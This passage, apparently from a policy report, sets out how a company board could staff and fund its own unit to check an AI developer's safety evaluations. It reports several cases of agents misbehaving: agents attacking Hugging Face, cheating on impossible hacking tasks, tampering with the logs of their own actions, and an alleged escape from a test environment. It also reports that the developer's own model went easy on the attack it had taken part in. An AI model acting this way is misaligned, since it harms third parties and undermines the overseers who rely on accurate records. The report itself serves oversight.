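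Citizenship is a harder barrier because waiting doesn't remove it. Non-US citizens, including permanent residents, can't hold an ordinary clearance. In rare cases the government grants them a limited access authorization, but it doesn't cover Top Secret information or Restricted Data. Many AI researchers are not US citizens, so requiring every analyst to hold a clearance would exclude some of the best candidates. It makes more sense to require one only for the few analysts who will handle classified results.

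The United Kingdom also requires an employer to sponsor the applicant. Its Security Check is for regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting is for top secret material. Residence matters more there than in the American system. Officials usually look for about five years in the country for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. A foreign researcher who has lived in Britain long enough may therefore qualify, although the government reserves some posts for British nationals. A British clearance would not give her access to American nuclear data.

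### What reaches an uncleared director

Most government testing of frontier models doesn't raise these problems. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and asked it to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. A company can show its board an unclassified CAISI report, subject to any confidentiality terms, and the board's staff can read it like any other evaluation.

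Directors learn much less about nuclear testing. Anthropic works with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it ran no nuclear evaluations itself and that NNSA shared only high-level metrics and guidance. NNSA's cleared experts can see the questions and the model's answers, and can judge how close an answer comes to something that works. An uncleared director presumably gets management's summary of the metrics.

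The director can't tell from such a summary whether the testers used a weak harness or an early checkpoint, two of the errors that a board staff exists to catch. But much of the information about how a test was run needn't be classified. The checkpoint's hash, the date of the test, the computing budget and whether the model's refusals were switched off reveal nothing about how to build a weapon. An uncleared analyst could ask for these details and compare the hash with that of the model the developer plans to release.

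### Three ways to cover the classified tests

A board could get clearances for two or three of its analysts. The government normally pays for contractors' background investigations, so the main difficulties are waiting for clearance, providing a secure room and finding suitable citizens. The analysts could work on unclassified tests while they wait. Once cleared, they might be able to read the government's full report and question the people who ran the test.

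Even with clearances, the staff couldn't explain what they had read to uncleared directors. They might tell the committee that management's summary is misleading but be unable to say why, so at least one committee member would need a clearance too. A retired official on the board may already have one, but the government can take it away. The NISPPAC minutes record contractors' frustration at the lack of guidance on orders that removed clearances from former senior intelligence officials on company boards. Some of those orders date back to January 2025. The staff's applications would go through the facility security officer, whom the chief executive appoints, so the board should track any delays.

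Relying on a government statement would be much cheaper. The agency that ran the test would write a few unclassified sentences and send them directly to the committee, so that management couldn't rewrite them. The agency would identify the checkpoint, describe the test settings, report whether the model crossed a level of concern agreed beforehand, and list any access the company refused. The directors would have to trust the agency's judgement, and the agency might not want to write anything the company could present as official approval. The agency might also be slow, or be a customer that wants the model released.

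The last option is to leave the area unchecked and say so in the memo. This costs nothing, and it may be the only honest option for a staff in its first year. For Model X, the memo might report that a government agency tested the model for nuclear risk, that the staff confirmed which checkpoint the agency tested, and that nobody working for the board has seen the result. Directors could then decide whether management's word is enough. After several releases, however, they may stop noticing the disclosure.

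The board could reasonably ask for the government statement from the first review and start clearing two analysts at the same time. Two analysts can check each other's reading, and the board keeps its access if one leaves. If the company has no classified testing, the board can skip the clearances.

### Dangerous findings that are not classified

A finding can be dangerous even if no government has classified it. Suppose during a re-run the model discovers an unknown flaw in widely used software, or corrects the step in a laboratory procedure where novices usually fail. The directors need to know that this happened, how reliably the model can do it and how much skill a user would need. They don't need the attack code or the corrected step, and a memo containing either would be dangerous to send to a dozen people.

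The staff should put such details in a separate annex that stays in the secure room. A second analyst and a suitable specialist should read it, because a claim that nobody else can examine is no better than management's word. Committee members should be able to read it there on request. The staff should decide what goes into the annex, since management could otherwise keep an embarrassing result out of the memo by calling it dangerous.

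Cyber and biological findings need different treatment. If a test finds a software flaw, the company should quickly tell the software's maintainers, because an attacker with a similar model could find it too, and the danger falls once they fix it. Nobody can patch a biological weakness in the same way, so as few people as possible should have the details. The analysts should also be careful about using another company's AI model to grade transcripts, because they may send that company the procedure they are trying to contain. Export controls can restrict sharing some unclassified technical information with foreign nationals, even colleagues in the same office, so the staff should get legal advice before a non-citizen works on these tests.

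METR (2026) has published a workable model for handling sensitive information that is not classified. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and puts the level in the names of documents and chat channels. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output. New employees practise answering awkward questions. METR's list of easy mistakes includes letting calendar entries appear on meeting-room displays and telling someone that METR does *not* have access to a model, which helps them work out which models it can access.

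### The staff's own security

METR had two security incidents in 2026 despite these precautions. In March, a researcher who had no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. An AI-written application on the server had a fault that silently turned off its login check, leaving it open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked an agent for the key that METR used to run public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free.

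METR (2026) explained in August that it had missed such heavy use because its own tests consume huge numbers of tokens and often produce odd error messages, so the theft looked like normal work. Nobody was paying for the credits, and the key had no spending limit.

In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing login details. Around the same time, METR accidentally left its database open to queries through its public transcript viewer. A bug made unpublished evaluation data reachable, including some from sensitive models that should not have been in that database. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read anything private.

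METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. This is METR's own account, and some AI companies it works with saw the post before publication, which led to minor wording changes. But METR had little reason to volunteer such embarrassing details, and an outside security firm validated its findings on the stolen key.

A board staff inside a developer would avoid some of these risks because it would not need a public website or keys that work outside the company. But outsiders also try to get into developers' restricted models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (April 2026) covered a report that members of a private online forum had gained access to that model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release.

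Even tools that an analyst builds in an afternoon should run only on company-managed machines. An alert should go off when use of the staff's compute quota doesn't match the day's planned runs, which might have exposed the March theft within hours. Someone should regularly check that no transcripts from unreleased models have ended up outside the staff's separate storage. An outside firm should test these defences every year and report to the board committee. Otherwise, management could justify cutting off the staff's access by citing a weakness that the committee had never heard of.

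## Staffing the unit and paying for it

A fifteen-day review is possible only if the reviewers are already in place when the checkpoint arrives. No developer has published a staffing plan for a board staff, so the headcounts and budgets below are estimates. Reported figures come with their source, and the rest are assumptions that a board could replace with its own numbers.

### The people a check needs

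Evaluation engineers, who re-run the tests, would be the largest group. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, a job advert from 2026, describes similar work: connecting models to a harness, running them on tasks, checking the results and spotting bugs in transcripts. The board's engineers would first reproduce management's number and then try to get a higher one. They would have to learn the developer's harness as well as any they bring. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its Codex harness when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, but a guide from the developer can't establish whether a stronger setup exists.

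A statistician decides how many runs to pay for and which transcripts people read, preferably before anyone sees the results. AISI's free tool for stopping tests early shows why this needs a specialist. According to AISI, the tasks have to run in random order, and the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, because the purpose of the test may be to find one rare success. An engineer could leave the tasks in their original order, from easy to hard, and get a misleading estimate.

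The cyber specialist checks whether a hacking task is fair before a model attempts it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what can happen without this check. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test called ExploitGym. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's target programs cannot be broken into in the way the task requires, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. A specialist who tried a sample of the tasks by hand might have found some of the impossible ones first.

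In biology, getting an answer out of a model and judging that answer take different skills. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI testers who sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. Engineers can do that, but the staff would need a biologist to tell directors whether the recipe would work and which step an amateur would fail at.

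An alignment specialist designs situations that might tempt a model to misbehave, and writes the definition of misbehaviour that everyone else uses. The definition can greatly change the result. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their transcripts were clearly interested in tampering with the record of their own actions. Their earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and counted some other kinds of tampering, were around 50%.

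The infrastructure engineer would manage the accounts, compute quota, stored transcripts and alerts, and would repair bad data. For example, the Hugging Face transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times and check their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

An auditor conducts the interviews, logs refused requests, and traces each number in the directors' paper to its source. She could come from internal audit or a regulator, and she doesn't need to write code. The lead chooses which claims to check, negotiates with management and briefs the directors. This may be the hardest post to fill, because the lead has to defend a technical finding against the company's head of research and then explain it to a director with no technical background.

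| Role | Reads and re-scores | Re-runs critical tests | Runs a parallel programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead and deputies | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Evaluation engineers | 2 | 8 | 28 |
| Statisticians | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Cyber specialists | outside help | 3 | 9 |
| Biologists | outside help | 2 | 7 |
| Alignment specialists | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Infrastructure engineers | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Auditors | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Managers of laboratory trials and human studies | 0 | 0 | 4 |
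| Total | 6 | 25 | 80 |

In the six-person unit, one of the two engineers would also look after the data, so the unit would have to borrow help from the company's IT staff. Relying on that help is tolerable for reading transcripts but risky for running private tests.

### How much work the release calendar creates

Anthropic released five models between 9 June and 28 September 2026, an average of one every four weeks. At that pace, a developer would release about 13 models a year. The estimates use 12 reviews a year, since some releases will be minor updates.

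METR's recent projects give some idea of how long the work takes. One METR employee spent three weeks, or about 15 working days, looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring. A similar exercise at OpenAI took one person from METR and one from Redwood Research three weeks, or about 30 person-days. Each exercise examined one kind of safeguard. If checking each of the three or four most important claims took as much effort, a review would need 45 to 120 person-days before anyone designed a new test.

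| Person-days for one review | Reads and re-scores | Re-runs critical tests | Runs a parallel programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing and ranking claims | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Recording checkpoint and settings | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Re-scoring transcripts | 30 | 40 | 120 |
| Re-running tests | 0 | 90 | 250 |
| Adding new tests | 0 | 60 | 250 |
| Interviews | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Memo and management's replies | 8 | 12 | 25 |
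| Follow-up after release | 6 | 11 | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 240 | 720 |

The smallest unit has 30 days for re-scoring. Ten are for two analysts to read about 300 transcripts, and the other 20 are for searching the remaining transcripts with software and checking the results.

A full-time employee works about 220 days a year after holidays and sickness. If she spends 132 of them (60%) on reviews and the rest on preparing tests, maintaining tools, training and hiring, twelve reviews a year would need 5.5 people at the first depth, 22 at the second and 65 or 66 at the third. These figures exclude the infrastructure engineers and study managers, because much of their work continues between reviews.

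The workload would exceed these averages when releases come close together. METR published the summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model, and Anthropic's next release came six days later. Two fifteen-day reviews that start four working days apart have to fit into 19 working days. The six-person unit would have 114 person-days for 108 days of work, as long as nobody took leave or did anything else. In the 25-person unit, the 22 people who do reviews would have 418 person-days for 458 days of work. The shortfall would be larger in practice, because a biologist can't fill in for a cyber specialist.

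Management should give the board a release calendar several months ahead, and the directors should decide which review gets the full staff when two overlap. This would be less wasteful than hiring enough staff for the busiest fortnight of the year. If the second model is a smaller model from the same family as the first, the staff might re-run only the tests on which the two could plausibly differ. Otherwise, the developer can delay the second release by a week.

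### What the people cost

In 2026, METR advertised the evaluation engineer's job at $286,000 to $503,000 a year. It advertised research jobs at $250,000 to $450,000, and was open to paying exceptional people much more. Pay has risen quickly. An earlier METR advert, *Senior Software Engineer*, offered about $241,000 to $318,000 when METR had about 20 people, though the jobs aren't identical. METR has to compete for people who might otherwise work at a developer, and it has said that fundraising limits its hiring to some degree.

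An employer can hire good people for less. Apart from its senior leaders, AISI's employees earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000), and The New York Times reports that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. They may see the work as public service. A company's board can't offer that as convincingly, so it would be unwise to count on paying less.

The budgets use average pay of $400,000, close to the middle of METR's range for evaluation engineers, and add 25% for payroll taxes, benefits and recruitment. METR, for example, matches employees' retirement savings up to 8% of salary. Each person would then cost $500,000 a year, or about $2,270 per working day. The figure includes no company shares.

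### What the tests cost

A single hacking run can be cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 per run and a maximum below $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens. Irregular, which ran its own hacking tests alongside AISI's, spent up to about $100 on some of its hardest challenges. The total is large because a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several attempts at each. Epoch AI's attempts at 68 problems with one model cost over $220,000 in all, although a cap of $300 per problem would suggest about $20,000.

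Long attacks are more expensive. Bowley estimated in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that Claude Mythos Preview cost $2,900 to $3,500 for each successful completion of AISI's 32-step network attack. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, so that works out to roughly $900 to $1,050 per attempt. Bowley is one practitioner and calls his arithmetic rough, but AISI has not contradicted the order of magnitude, and $1,000 is a reasonable planning figure for a run of 100 million tokens.

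For each review, the 25-person unit would make 200 long runs at $1,000 each and 5,000 short runs at $20 each, for a total of $300,000. The short runs might be 100 tasks with ten attempts each under five settings. Searching 3,000 transcripts with AI tools, at an assumed $33 each, would add $100,000. The six-person unit would pay only for the search. The 80-person unit would make ten times as many runs and search five times as many transcripts, at a cost of $3.5 million per review. All three units would also set aside $800,000 a year, enough to analyse two incidents on the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

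The 25-person unit would need a large token quota to use this money. If every run reached its limit, the unit would process 270 billion tokens in eight days, or about 23 million a minute around the clock. A developer can supply that much, since OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators a limit of 40 million tokens a minute and later raised it to 400 million. But at the 200 million tokens a day in the earlier example, most of the engineers would be idle.

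Some tests need people for comparison. To judge whether a model matches a skilled hacker, the staff could pay ten professionals to attempt the same attack. At Bowley's rate of $125 to $190 an hour for an expert in Britain, ten attempts at AISI's 20-hour network attack would cost up to $38,000. Recruiting and supervising the experts might double that to $76,000. The budget covers five such groups a year in the middle unit and 40 in the largest.

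The cost of a laboratory trial is the least certain number here. A trial as large as the one published in February 2026, which had 153 novices, might cost $30,000 per participant for wages, materials, supervision and secure laboratory space, or about $5 million. The middle unit would commission one trial every two years, and the largest two a year.

Smaller projects are a cheaper way to fill gaps. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, lists $500,000 for FAR.AI's work on evaluations of AI manipulation and $200,000 for a six-month task force run by Apart Research. If the six-person unit hired a hacker and a biologist for five days per review at Bowley's higher rate, it would spend about $180,000 on outside specialists and could still commission a project the size of Apart's.

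### Three budgets

| Estimated annual cost, $ million | Reads and re-scores (6 people) | Re-runs critical tests (25) | Runs a parallel programme (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at $500,000 each | 3.0 | 12.5 | 40.0 |
| Compute for 12 reviews | 1.2 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Compute for two incidents | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Human comparison groups | 0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Laboratory trials | 0 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| Outside specialists and small projects | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
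| Secure rooms, equipment, security tests, legal advice | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Total | 6.0 | 23.5 | 102.8 |

For $6 million a year, directors would find out whether management's paper matches the records and whether the grading was fair. But the most important finding about Model X came from a re-run, so a similar review would need something like the middle unit. A developer that can't fill 25 posts quickly could start with the smaller unit and hire engineers first as it expands.

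The parallel programme is harder to justify. It would give directors a second measurement of almost everything, but some of the money would pay for repeating tests that nobody doubts. It would also need 80 people with scarce skills, and many of them would probably come from the evaluation teams at this developer or its rivals. The extra checks would not justify weakening those teams.

### How existing evaluators are funded

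The estimates are in line with what independent evaluators spend. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to a tax filing cited by CNBC. A grant announced in METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) brought it about $17 million. In a November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) wrote that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Its funding has since grown sharply, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC reports that it has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

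The $71 million in commitments comes to $1.4 million for each of the 50 people, but it may cover several years. METR's cash also understates the cost of its work, because the companies it evaluates give it model access and tokens. The three budgets above come to between $0.9 million and $1.3 million per person, including compute.

AISI is closer in size to the parallel programme. It reports funding of £66 million (about $88 million) per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The comparison is loose because AISI also funds outside research and has priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. Its American counterpart, CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times. One developer's board could therefore spend more than twice as much on checking that developer as the US government spends on its centre for testing all of them.

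Nobody has settled who should pay for independent evaluation. METR does not take payment from developers for evaluations. It accepts donations from their employees, except senior decision-makers, and keeps these below half of its funding. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture directly for the work of evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. CNBC reports that Anthropic acknowledged there was no settled funding system and that it wants the money eventually to come from pooled or government sources. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August.

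The company would pay for a board staff, so the staff would not have to raise money. That makes hiring easier, since a candidate can see that the job will still exist in three years. But the staff's whole budget would come from the company it checks, so the directors rather than the finance department would have to set it.

### Why the compute bill will grow

Staffing costs should be fairly stable, but compute costs probably won't be. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected the prices of running AI models on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. But the price of running the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18, because they were bigger and used more reasoning tokens.

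A board staff mostly faces the rising price, because it has to test the newest model at its best. It benefits from the falling price only when it runs an older model for comparison. If compute costs triple, the 25-person unit's total rises from $23.5 million to about $35 million the following year, almost half of it for compute. If they rise 18-fold, the total reaches about $119 million. Gundlach and colleagues studied mainly short questions and programming tasks, so the upper figure may not apply to long attacks. A board that fixes its compute budget for three years could still spend it all in one.

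Longer tasks are another reason to expect growth. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time the task would take a skilled human. An hour-long task needs millions of tokens, and a week-long task needs billions. When AISI raised its token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, the longest hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time went from about two hours to about 14 hours. At the price assumed above, a run of a billion tokens would cost $10,000. Two hundred such runs would cost $2 million, five times the compute budget for a whole review.

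The statistician can help the staff decide how much to spend by plotting success against tokens. The plot shows whether more spending is still revealing new ability, and the staff can stop once the curve is flat. Irregular has proposed also measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is very high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when extra tokens only prolong failed attempts. The lowest cost per success also gives directors a rough estimate of what the attack would cost a criminal. A hostile government wouldn't stop at the budget that produces it, though, so the staff should use larger budgets when testing for rare and catastrophic abilities.

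### Revenue and days of delay

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. That is about $178 million a day. At that rate, revenue would cover the six-person unit in 50 minutes, the 25-person unit in about three hours, and the parallel programme in about 14 hours. A developer of this size can't credibly claim that any of them is unaffordable.

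Delaying releases could cost the company much more than paying the staff. Suppose a new model would increase revenue by 10%. Each day of delay would then cost up to $18 million in sales, though the company would recover some of those sales later. If 12 reviews each delayed a release by one day, the loss could reach $214 million, about nine times the budget of the 25-person unit.

These numbers are a reason to hire more people. The middle unit costs about as much per year as 1.3 days of delay to one release. If a few more engineers allow the staff to finish alongside management's tests instead of after them, the avoided delay would quickly cover the engineers' cost. Hiring helps only up to a point, because some tests take a fixed time and new people need supervision. Giving the staff an early checkpoint costs nothing and may save more days than hiring another ten employees.

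Management may attribute every launch delay to the board staff. Directors should separate the days lost because the staff was slow from the days they chose to wait because the staff found a problem. If re-running an evaluation shows that the model can take over a company's network, the developer needs the extra days to add safeguards, and would have needed them even without a board staff.

### Whether AI agents could replace the analysts

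The budgets are already based on AI tools doing most of the reading, because it would take people too long and cost too much. Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was three million tokens, or roughly 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours for each transcript. Reading them all would take about 110 working years and cost around $55 million in staff time. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, and all their AI use cost about $400,000.

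The investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large groups of sub-agents, and they openly reported the agents' mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When agents searched for transcripts in which a model had faked the record of its commands, they found 96 but missed a known case, that of the agent that had set up the main message board. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote on X that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

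The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Three people couldn't check that much in the time they had, so they often had to rely on it unchecked. Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they also write that the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI. Better prompts helped somewhat.

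Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents can take over a whole research project. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of API credits for each paper and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both of their papers, scoring them two and one out of six overall.

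A board staff could make the same mistakes that led to the rejections. The agents proposed sensible ideas, dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as real findings. An analyst who did the same with a hacking test would tell directors that a model can't carry out an attack when it had only failed a few badly chosen tasks. The agents also gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, left more than half of their API budget unspent, and answered criticism by adding caveats instead of running better experiments.

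Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models have appeared since, so a staff should repeat this kind of test on whichever agent it plans to use, for example by giving the agent an old review whose problems are already known.

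On present evidence, agents could reduce the number of evaluation engineers needed, since they can write test code, repair a harness and repeat runs. They couldn't replace the people who choose which claims to check, decide whether the evidence is sufficient and answer the directors' questions. The six-person unit is made up almost entirely of such people, so it could not shrink much. An analyst should read the relevant transcript passage before including an agent's report of misconduct in the memo. If the agent finds nothing, she can judge how far to trust that result by how well it has detected known cases hidden in its test material.

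### Using the developer's own model to check itself

The most convenient analysis tool inside a developer is the developer's own model. In the Hugging Face investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol analysed an attack it had taken part in. About 5% of the agents involved were running Sol, and almost all the others an unreleased OpenAI model.

Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

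The investigators saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Sol had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading the transcripts might have made it more inclined to do so again. A simpler possibility is that a model finds reasoning like its own persuasive. Either effect would tend to make the developer's model look better than it is.

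A board staff that relies on a company's model also depends on management in practice. Sol's filters against hacking content interfered with the analysis at first, and OpenAI had to provide access without them. The staff would need the company's permission for such changes, and perhaps its help whenever the model is updated.

A model from another company would be less likely to share the same blind spots, but sending it the transcripts could reveal the developer's secrets to a rival. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, avoids this because the staff can run it on its own machines. However, it will usually be weaker than the model under review and could miss more. An older model from the same developer has a longer record for the staff to examine, though it may share some habits with its successor.

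The best arrangement is probably to use two models. The developer's strongest model could search all the transcripts, while an open-weight model from another maker re-reads a random sample and every transcript the first model cleared in the highest-risk tests. Analysts would read the cases where the two disagree. They should also hide known cases of misconduct by the developer's own model among cases by other companies' models. If the developer's model clears the developer's cases more often than the others, the staff can measure the bias and report its size to the directors.

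## Keeping the staff independent of management

A chief executive can weaken a board staff while granting its every request, for example by recommending a head who avoids conflict or offering its best analyst a better job on the product team. Directors can prevent much of this by settling the staff's terms of employment before it writes its first unwelcome memo, because any later change will look like a reward or a punishment.

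### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety and alignment. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research.

OpenAI says it fired the three for violating its policies on handling sensitive information. In a note included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders describe a breach of trust beyond anything in the open letter the three had published, and say OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also said that all three had violated policies more than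 once, and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group.

Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that, in his exit call, the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed that access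 for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, and OpenAI may have evidence it can't lawfully or fairly publish. But its other employees now have to decide what to tell investigators without knowing why it fired these three, and some will probably say less. In their letter to OpenAI's directors, the SSC and others, the three asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, called the quality of those rules a key early test.

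The board's analysts would handle sensitive information every day, so a manager who wanted to remove one could probably find a policy breach. The employees they interview would be more exposed to retaliation, because they work for management. thezvi recalls the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI used a pretext to fire him for taking security concerns to the board. Employees who believe him will hesitate to talk to anyone who reports to directors.

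The board should adopt a written rule that any employee may answer the staff's questions and show it records without asking a manager. If management wants to dismiss someone who has spoken to the staff in the past year, the committee should see the evidence first. The committee shouldn't have an automatic veto, because an employee who was leaking secrets could then protect himself by asking for an interview.

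### What California alleges

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

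Press coverage of the suit mentions no allegation about what OpenAI's directors knew or what management told them. The closest allegation is about what OpenAI told the public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators there had been more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks, and a company may need time to investigate an incident before disclosing it. Still, the SSC should know whether its own briefings gave the lower or the higher number, and a board staff with access to the incident records could check by counting the incidents itself.

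The state also alleges in its suit that an agent escaped its test environment during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Management could truthfully tell directors that monitoring had caught the escape almost immediately and leave out the two-hour delay.

### How banks challenge their own models

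Banks use mathematical models to estimate how much money they could lose, and the people who build or use a model usually want a quick approval. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two of the main American bank supervisors, issued guidance that called for "effective challenge" of these models, meaning critical analysis by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. These reviewers need to understand the model, have no incentive to approve it, and have enough standing in the bank that others act on their findings.

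JPMorgan Chase's model reviewers were a separate group, but they still approved a faulty model at the end of January 2012. The office behind the "London Whale" loss was exceeding its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. An analyst in that office had built the new model, which gave lower figures. A year after the approval, the bank's internal task force reported that the office had pressed the reviewers to finish quickly and that the reviewers had required only limited testing against past results. The reviewers knew that employees copied data between spreadsheets by hand, but they accepted a promise to automate this, and nobody followed up.

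One of the spreadsheets divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the volatility it calculated. In April the bank reported that the office's average value at risk for the first quarter was $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and revised the figure to $129 million.

The reviewers had the skills to find the error and worked outside the trading office, but they apparently lacked the standing to leave that office over its limit until they finished their review. A board staff would come under the same pressure in the last days before a launch. It should be able to report a claim as unconfirmed when time runs out, and management shouldn't be able to treat a missed deadline as consent. If the directors approve a release on condition that management fixes something later, the condition needs a deadline and a named analyst to check that it has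 been met.

### Statisticians who work for trial committees

Large clinical trials have a closer equivalent to a board staff in the statistician who serves the data monitoring committee. This committee of outside doctors and statisticians looks at the results while the trial is running and advises whether to stop it, for example because the drug is harming patients. Like outside directors, its members have other jobs and meet only a few times during a trial. They rely on the statistician, who knows which patients received the drug, to prepare the analyses. In guidance from 2006, the US Food and Drug Administration advised that a trial's integrity may be best protected if this statistician is external to the drug company.

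The committee usually meets in two parts. The company's representatives attend the open session, where they see combined results that don't reveal how well the drug works. They then leave, and the committee discusses the unblinded data with its statistician. A board committee could do the same, hearing management first and then talking to its own staff without executives present. It should do this at every review, so that asking executives to leave doesn't signal a problem.

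The drug company normally pays for the committee and the statistician, so company money doesn't by itself rule out independent analysis. It helps that everyone agrees before the trial begins how strong the evidence must be to stop early. Directors and management could also agree, before testing starts, which results would hold back a release. The comparison is weaker on secrecy, because an AI developer's managers already have their own results for the model and can prepare arguments against the staff's findings.

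A monitoring board can also act when a company misreports its results. On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a large American trial. The trial's monitoring board quickly told the company and two US government agencies that the announcement might have relied on outdated data. One of the agencies made the concern public, and within days AstraZeneca published a figure of 76% from a fuller analysis. The difference was small, but the board could raise its concern because it had seen the newer data and could report to agencies outside the company.

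### Two designs for internal audit at AI developers

In a 2023 article since accepted by the journal *Risk Analysis*, Schuett proposes that internal audit report to the board's audit committee. A chief risk officer would tell directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit would tell them how far to trust that account, for example by warning that the method for evaluating risks is flawed. The auditors would also check whether the company follows its own safety policy.

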